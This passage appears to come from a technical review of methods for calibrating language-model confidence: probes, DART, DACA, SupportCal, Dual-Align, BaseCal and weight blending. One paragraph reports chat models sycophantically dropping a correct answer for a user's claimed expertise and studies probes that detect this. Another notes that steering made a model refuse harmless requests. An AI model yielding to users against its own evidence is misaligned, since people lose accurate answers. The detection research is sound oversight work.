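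Probes usually need more labels than a simple threshold. The threshold that Plaut and colleagues tested needed about 20 labeled examples, while these probes used hundreds or thousands. Probes may not need that many, however. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a probe based on attention patterns performed about as well with a fifth of its training data as with all of it. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.867, almost the same as logistic regression on hidden states.

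### Fine-tuning along directions for ambiguity

DART, the fine-tuning method of Nikas and colleagues, uses hidden states to guide changes to the model's token probabilities, which a probe leaves unchanged. It starts with 907 pairs of sentences, each an ambiguous sentence and a clearer rewrite. "John and Anna are married", for example, may mean that they are married to each other or to other people. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, the team averaged the differences between the paired sentences' hidden states to get a direction.

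DART then trains the model on questions with known answers, using the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\lVert(I-P)(h-h_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $h_0$ and $h$ are the hidden states before and after the change, and $P$ projects onto the ambiguity directions. The second term penalizes changes in all other directions. Its weight $\lambda$ is the probability of the right answer, so the penalty gets 90% of the weight when that probability is 0.9 and 20% when it is 0.2, with the rest going to the cross-entropy.

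Adding an ambiguity direction to the hidden states without fine-tuning helped much less. For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, this lowered the calibration error only from 0.543 to 0.458. It also made the answers worse, reducing their word overlap with the reference answers from 0.554 to 0.504.

DART's lower calibration error on this test brought little practical benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. Nikas and colleagues also report AUC-EURO, which combines calibration with how useful the confidence is for decisions. The score was 0.540 for the untreated model, 0.777 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.778 after DART. On multiple-choice questions, DART was consistently better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning when the confidence came from the logits.

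Stated confidence was much less well calibrated than confidence from the logits and generally improved less. With Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions, DART raised the AUC-EURO of stated confidence on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA.

Simple recalibration of logit confidence often worked even better when combined with ordinary fine-tuning or DART, although the gains were not always additive. When Nikas and colleagues added the directions without fine-tuning, the gain in AUC-EURO remained after recalibration in only one of seven models. In the other six, recalibration alone matched any benefit from the directions. They acknowledge that DART's results do not prove that the directions represent ambiguity.

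### New benchmarks and subjects

Probes often lose their advantage when the questions change. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge them with "Yes" or "No". They trained probes on 512 examples of each class to predict either whether the verdict was correct or whether the program was correct. They used two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (competition problems) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). The table gives the probe's AUROC, then the AUROC of the token probability of the verdict or of "Yes".

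| Model and target | Trained and tested on LiveCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench | Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, verdict | 0.699, 0.672 | 0.480, 0.552 | 0.639, 0.555 | 0.516, 0.669 |
| gpt-oss 20B, verdict | 0.829, 0.569 | 0.478, 0.598 | 0.507, 0.597 | 0.476, 0.544 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, program | 0.844, 0.815 | 0.656, 0.650 | 0.688, 0.648 | 0.697, 0.815 |
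| gpt-oss 20B, program | 0.793, 0.723 | 0.575, 0.648 | 0.649, 0.646 | 0.690, 0.721 |

The probe ranked better than the token probability in seven of eight comparisons on the benchmark it was trained on, but in only one of eight on the other benchmark, and then by just 0.006. An operator who cannot label examples from a new task would usually have done better with the token probability.

Changing the programming language hurt the probes less. For gpt-oss, the probe's AUROC for program correctness fell from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as the token probability's 0.691. For Qwen3-Coder, it fell from 0.878 to 0.790, still above the token probability's 0.755. The probes also remained better than the token probability at predicting whether a verdict was right.

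Campos and colleagues tried to make the probes more robust by restricting them to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They found this part by copying pieces of one input's hidden state into another's and checking whether the verdict changed to match. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, a probe that read only six dimensions had an AUROC of 0.728 when the language changed, versus 0.668 for the ordinary probe. The method did not reliably help with gpt-oss or when the benchmark changed.

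Much of the probes' signal reflected the difficulty of the problem. When ranking different programs for the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. A developer can use such a probe to identify which problems need more testing, but it is a poor way to choose among several solutions.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama 3.1 8B trained on simple true and false statements generally ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may give a cleaner signal because exam questions differ in many ways besides whether the answer is right.

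### From the base model to the post-trained model

If post-training leaves the internal signal intact, a probe trained on the base model should still work on the post-trained one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with true and false statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States". The probe's weights are the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. Across six datasets, a probe trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 93.2% accuracy on the post-trained version's hidden states, compared with 92.7% for a probe trained on the post-trained version itself.

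Other internal directions change much more. When Du and colleagues added the post-trained model's refusal direction to that model's hidden states, it refused all the harmless requests in their test. When they added the base model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8%.

Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons as a possible cause of the change in confidence. These neurons sharpen or soften the output distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens, much as temperature does. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the team concluded that these neurons do not explain the change. However, the comparison covered only the weights, so the models could still differ in how strongly these neurons fire.

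Probes may also transfer better on some tasks than on others. Like BaseCal, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) uses a learned map between the hidden states of two models. With a general map, probes moved from four base models to their instruction-tuned versions recovered 85% of their performance on TruthfulQA but only 44% on ARC's science questions. Including prompts from the task when fitting the map raised these figures to 99% and 80%.

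Miao and Ungar found that a direction for stated confidence also survives post-training. Subtracting the base model's direction from the hidden states of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. They take this as a sign that the model is overconfident because it fails to use an internal signal, not because it lost that signal. But the direction controls what the model states, so its survival does not show that the signal for accuracy survived. A more direct test would be to train a probe on whether a base model's own answers are right, then apply it to the post-trained model's answers.

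Post-training can also make a probe trained on one kind of error worse at detecting another. Ying and colleagues asked models science questions, then repeated each question with a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements detected these responses with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. Developers who use probes to check a preference-tuned model should therefore train them on examples in which the model gives in to a user too, because a probe trained only on factual statements may miss such cases.

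## Experiments on using the base model as a reference

Probes and fitted temperatures both need answers labeled right or wrong. Several teams have tried to avoid labels by using the base model as the reference, since it is usually better calibrated than its post-trained version. These methods need only questions and, for most of them, the base model's weights.

### Fitting a temperature without labels

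Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, introduced disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) for multiple-choice questions. The operator follows four steps:

1. Run both models on the same unlabeled questions and record the probability of each option.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models favor the same option.
3. Find the single temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on those questions.
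4. Divide the post-trained model's logits by this temperature on all new questions.

After step 3, the operator no longer needs the base model. Let $p_i$ be the base model's probability for option $i$, $z_i$ the post-trained model's logit and $q_i(\tau)$ its probability at temperature $\tau$. The fit minimizes the average KL divergence

$$\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i(\tau)}$$

### Why disagreements push the temperature too high

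Suppose a question has two options. The base model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the post-trained model prefers B. Changing the temperature can't make the two models match, because it never changes which option is more likely. As the temperature goes to infinity, the post-trained model's probability for B approaches 50%, which is as close as it can get to the base model's 40%.

A few such questions can distort the fit for all the others. Suppose every question has two options and the post-trained model's preferred answer always leads by 4 logits, which gives a confidence of 98%. On half the questions the models agree, and the base model assigns the shared answer a probability of 80%. On the other half they disagree, and the base model assigns the post-trained model's answer 30%. Fitting the temperature to all the questions lowers the post-trained model's confidence to 55%, the average of 80%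 and 30%, at a temperature of about 20. Fitting it only to the questions where the models agree gives 80%, at a temperature of 2.9.

If the post-trained model is right on 80% of the agreed questions and 60% of the disputed ones, its accuracy is 70%. The full fit leaves the model underconfident by 15 percentage points. DACA ignores the disputed questions, so it leaves the model overconfident by 10 points.

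Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. This is correct for two options but not always for more. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, derive the exact condition. The best temperature is finite if and only if

$$\sum_i p_i z_i > \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i$$

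Suppose the post-trained model's logits are 4, 3.5, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. The models prefer different options, and the base model gives the post-trained model's top choice a probability of less than a quarter. But the average logit is 3.25 when weighted by the base model's probabilities, which is higher than the unweighted average of 1.88, so the best temperature is finite, at about 2.1. Both models give most of their probability to the same two options, so the question still helps determine how far to soften the probabilities.

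### How well DACA works

On MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for a temperature fitted to labels. The comparison slightly favors DACA because the team fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, with few labeled questions per subject. MMLU has only about 250 test questions per subject, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of several points by chance.

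The result is clearer on the medical questions in MedMCQA. DACA lowered the ECE of Llama 3 70B from 19.8 to 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for calibration with labels. It also lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B versions from different stages of post-training, from 14.9 to 4.6 after supervised fine-tuning, from 25.1 to 5.4 after DPO, and from 25.2 to 6.0 after RLVR.

Part of this success may come from two offsetting errors. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right, because among questions on which the base model is 70% confident, the post-trained model probably agrees more often when the answer is correct. DACA's temperature would then be too high for questions on which the models agree and too low for those on which they disagree, but it could still be about right on average.

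For open questions, Luo and colleagues applied DACA to P(True), which turns judging an answer into a choice between two options. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0 to 5.2 points. But its Brier score afterwards was 0.252 and its cross-entropy was 0.698, while assigning 50% to every answer would give 0.25 and 0.693. Despite the low ECE, the model's confidence was therefore no more useful than a constant.

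### Weighting disagreements instead of discarding them

DACA discards many questions. Across the models that Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, a post-trained model and its base disagreed on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When the researchers put these questions back into the fit a few at a time, calibration improved until roughly 40% to 60% of them were included, then got worse.

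SupportCal gives every agreed question a weight of 1 and every disputed question a weight of

$$w=\frac{p_{\hat y}}{\max_i p_i}\times c$$

Here $p_{\hat y}$ is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer. The fraction is close to 1 if the base model nearly chose the same answer and close to 0 if it gave that answer almost no probability. The factor $c$ is the average of the same fraction over one to four other base models of similar size. The method picks the combination of models that gives the disputed answers the most support on average.

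In the two-option example, the fraction is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If $c$ is 0.6, the weight is 0.26, and the fitted confidence is

$$\frac{0.8+0.26\times 0.3}{1.26}\approx 0.70$$

at a temperature of 4.8. This happens to match the accuracy in the example. Nothing guarantees such a match, because the weights depend on what several base models find probable, and these models may share a mistake.

The table gives the mean ECE in percentage points. CAPE, which also needs no labels, averages the post-trained model's predictions over different orders of the options and uses no base model.

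| Dataset | Untreated | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 31.93 | 17.96 | 6.65 | 5.07 |
| MathQA, 7 models | 26.35 | 7.53 | 7.79 | 5.70 |
| TweetEval Sentiment, 6 models | not given | not given | 16.59 | 15.06 |

SupportCal improved on DACA for almost every model, but usually only slightly. Gemma 3 4B accounts for a third of the total gain on MedMCQA, and Yi 1.5 9B accounts for more than half of the gain on MathQA, where its ECE fell from 19.8 to 11.3. Reordering the options did about as well as DACA on MathQA. On TweetEval, which asks for the sentiment of short posts, an error of 15 points remained, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable. The base models may also be poorly calibrated on that task, in which case no way of weighting the questions would help much.

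The other base models do affect the result. With the fraction alone as the weight, Qwen2.5 14B had an ECE of 8.4 on MathQA, worse than the 6.1 it had with DACA. Including $c$ brought the ECE back to 6.1, so the more elaborate method did no better than DACA on this model.

### Matching the layers as well as the output

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements differently. Its method, Dual-Align, compares how the pre-trained and post-trained models arrive at an answer, layer by layer.

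They apply each model's output layer to its hidden state after every layer, which gives a provisional probability for each option. These probabilities stay similar throughout when the models' final answers agree, but tend to separate sharply at one layer when they don't. Dual-Align finds the layer with the largest jump, $\Delta$, in divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1.

From that layer on, it takes the model's logit for its final answer at each layer, applies a softmax across the layers, and computes the entropy $E$. Suppose the logits over three layers are 10, 14 and 20. The last layer then gets nearly all the weight, and the entropy is 0.02. At a temperature of 5, the logits become 2, 2.8 and 4, and the entropy rises to 0.80. Dual-Align chooses the temperature that minimizes the average of

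$$(1-\Delta)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p\,\|\,q(\tau)\bigr)+\Delta\,\bigl(E_{\text{post}}(\tau)-E_{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

The fit mostly matches the models' output probabilities if the models followed nearly the same path, and gives more weight to matching the entropies if their paths separated sharply. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU: untreated, DACA, Dual-Align, labeled temperature | MedMCQA: untreated, DACA, Dual-Align, labeled temperature |
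|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8, 7.8, 2.9, 1.5 | 16.9, 5.1, 4.7, 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7, 5.1, 2.4, 2.3 | 26.9, 4.9, 3.5, 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8, 16.8, 5.2, 5.2 | 37.1, 26.9, 12.9, 6.9 |

Dual-Align beat DACA in all six comparisons and matched the labeled temperature in three. But the DACA results for Gemma are suspiciously poor. Luo, Lin and colleagues also ran DACA on Gemma 3 27B with MedMCQA and reported an ECE of 3.9 points, compared with 26.9 in the table. The prompts and fitting procedures may differ, and a gap this large makes it hard to tell how much of Dual-Align's advantage comes from its design.

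Both parts of the loss seem to contribute. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, matching only the outputs on all questions gave 10.3 points, and matching only the entropies gave 6.1. Searching for the right layer adds less. A fixed start at three quarters of the network's depth gave 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the search, a difference within the variation between runs.

It is less clear why the entropy across layers should be related to accuracy. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on calibration error that shrinks as the two entropies approach each other, but the bound also includes a constant that is small only if the base model's entropy is close to the entropy the post-trained model would have at its ideal temperature for each question. Whether they are close is what an operator would want to know.

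### Having the base model score the answer

These three methods need both models to choose from the same options, so they are hard to apply to free-form answers, which two models seldom write identically. BaseCal, by Tan and colleagues, scores whatever answer the post-trained model gave. One version, ReEval, gives the base model the question and the finished answer, then uses the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence.

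This requires running a second model of the same size on every answer. The version called Proj replaces that run with a linear map. Tan and colleagues feed the same questions and answers through both models and collect the final hidden states, $h_{\text{post}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$. They then fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimize

$$\lVert W h_{\text{post}}+b-h_{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

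They use up to 10,000 questions per dataset, without an answer key. In use, the base model's output layer turns the mapped states into token probabilities, and their average again serves as the confidence. The table gives the ECE on two sets of factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: untreated, ReEval, Proj, labeled temperature | Natural Questions: untreated, ReEval, Proj, labeled temperature |
|---|---|---|
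| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.031, 0.039, 0.023 | 0.453, 0.246, 0.249, 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341, 0.112, 0.139, 0.090 | 0.556, 0.316, 0.338, 0.130 |
| Olmo2 7B | 0.212, 0.027, 0.031, 0.029 | 0.440, 0.230, 0.271, 0.074 |

On TriviaQA, BaseCal did nearly as well as a temperature fitted to labels. On Natural Questions, it removed only about half of the calibration error, leaving an ECE of 0.25, which is far too high for a fixed threshold. Larger models did better, at least on TriviaQA, where the ECE with ReEval fell from 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.044 for the 72B version.

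The linear map comes close to the full base model in most cases, so much of what the base model would have computed can still be recovered from the post-trained model's hidden states. The length of the mapped state matters as well as its direction. Fitting only the direction raised the ECE for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.613, probably because the length scales the logits as a temperature does.

When the team fitted Proj on one factual dataset and tested it on another, its ECE changed by less than 0.001 on average, while the ECE of a labeled temperature rose by 0.089. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labeled temperature would still be better calibrated on new questions. Its average ECE over the four factual datasets started at 0.063, so it would rise to about 0.15, while Proj would stay at about 0.20.

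### Wording and truth

A base model's probability for an answer reflects how likely the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be true. Averaging over tokens can inflate this probability, as it does for full-sentence answers. If the base model gives the three tokens of a name probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.99, the average is 0.75, although the probability of the whole name is only about 0.3. The inflation is largest when the model gives the answer a low probability, which may be why BaseCal leaves so much error on harder datasets.

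Wording can also lower the score, because a base model may give little probability to the opening of a polite chat reply even if the fact that follows is correct. Tan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting five examples of short answers in every prompt, so that the same style was likely under both models. Ordinary chat traffic has no such examples, and Kim and Kang showed that a token's probability depends heavily on the text before it. To use BaseCal on long replies, an operator would first have to extract the short answer or rewrite it in a standard form.

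The other weakness is that a base model's calibration applies to its own answers. When it generates an answer to which it assigns 20% probability, that answer is right about 20% of the time. The post-trained model may give the same answer because post-training taught it the fact or the method, in which case the answer may be right 90% of the time. It may also give that answer because raters like it, even though it is wrong.

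The high disagreement rate on MathQA shows that the base and tuned models can often give different answers to problems that require calculation. The result for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialized in mathematics, is consistent with this concern. In tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues, DACA left it with an ECE of 7.5 points on MathQA, compared with 3.0 for a temperature fitted with labels. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods gave similar ECEs of 5.8 and 5.5. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but heavier training on checkable tasks would probably widen the gap in ability between the base and tuned versions.

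### Whether the ranking improves

None of the four methods has a reported AUROC. A large change in AUROC would be surprising for DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align, because each produces a single temperature, which largely preserves the order of the confidences.

Luo, Wang and colleagues show that answers above any fixed confidence threshold are more often right after DACA. But DACA also softens the probabilities, so fewer answers pass the threshold. Raising the threshold for an untreated model could have much the same effect, so this test does not show that DACA helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

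BaseCal computes a new score and could improve the ranking. The Brier scores offer indirect evidence on whether it does, because when two scores have the same low ECE, the one with the lower Brier score usually separates right from wrong answers better. On TriviaQA, ReEval and the labeled temperature have nearly the same ECE for Llama 3.1 8B, and their Brier scores are 0.172 and 0.170. For Olmo2 7B, the Brier scores are 0.195 and 0.194. The base model's score therefore seems to separate right from wrong answers about as well as the post-trained model's own score.

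On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, by contrast, ReEval had better Brier scores than DACA. The scores were 0.147 and 0.180 for Llama, with ECEs of 0.038 and 0.047, and 0.172 and 0.190 for Olmo2. A plausible reason is that ReEval gives a low confidence whenever the base model favors another letter, and this disagreement is itself a sign that the answer may be wrong.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) directly measures how well a similar score ranks answers. One model answers, a second model reads the answer once, and the answer's perplexity under the second model serves as the warning. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests the value of adding a second model but doesn't test a base model in that role.

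On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the entropy of the answering model's own probabilities. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the answering model's entropy did slightly better, at 0.779 against 0.750. The Brier scores for BaseCal show the same split between multiple-choice and open questions.

The second model helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. On MMLU, pairs of similar size from different families did as well as pairs with a much stronger second model. But when Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA with supporting text, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. A base model is an unpromising second model because it learned its facts from the same text as its post-trained version, so the two probably share more misconceptions than models from different developers do.

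### Mixing the two models' weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, change the model itself. They blend the weights of the base and post-trained versions, with a share $\lambda$ for the post-trained one, and do no further training. In the simplest form, each weight becomes

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

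Their main results come from blending along an arc instead of a straight line, but both methods show the same pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, a blend with $\lambda=0.9$ lowered ECE from 0.198 to 0.074, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, a blend with $\lambda=0.7$ lowered ECE from 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0%.

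These are the best blends for each benchmark, and finding them requires labels. Hu and colleagues report that a default of $\lambda=0.5$ also works well across benchmarks, and that the choice of $\lambda$ matters less for larger models.

Blending changes what the model writes, unlike a temperature or a separate score. As the base model's share grows, the blend follows instructions less well and produces more toxic output. Hu and colleagues found no blend that was less safe than the base model, but a chat service needs to be safer than a base model. An operator would have to repeat the safety tests on the blend before using it, which may cost more than labeling a few hundred answers.

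### Closed models and long reasoning

Developers of closed models do not release base weights, so blending and the linear map cannot be used on these models. DACA can instead use a base model from another family. On MedMCQA, using Gemma 3 12B as the reference for GPT-4o lowered its ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 points. The ECE was 8.0 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 7.8 with Qwen2.5 7B. The same three small models lowered the ECE of DeepSeek-V3, which has open weights but takes a lot of compute to run, from 20.5 to about 7.

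These models are much weaker than GPT-4o, but that seems to matter little, perhaps because the fit estimates only one number. The operator still needs GPT-4o's probabilities for the options, and the newest closed models often do not return them. An operator who has only the text could have an open base model score the finished answer, as ReEval does. Tan and colleagues tested this only with each model's own base model.

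These experiments also leave out long answers and complex reasoning, where a base model's score is hard to interpret. If the base model reads the whole solution first, it may give the final number a probability close to 1 even when an earlier step is wrong, because the number follows from the preceding text. If it sees only the question, it has to score the answer without doing the calculation.

The closest test again used instruction-tuned models. Gorbett and Jana found that the perplexity of the written solution under a second model had an average AUROC of only 0.623 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. When the second model solved the problem itself and they checked whether the two answers matched, the AUROC was 0.898. That check needs no probabilities from either model, but the second model must write a full solution to every problem.
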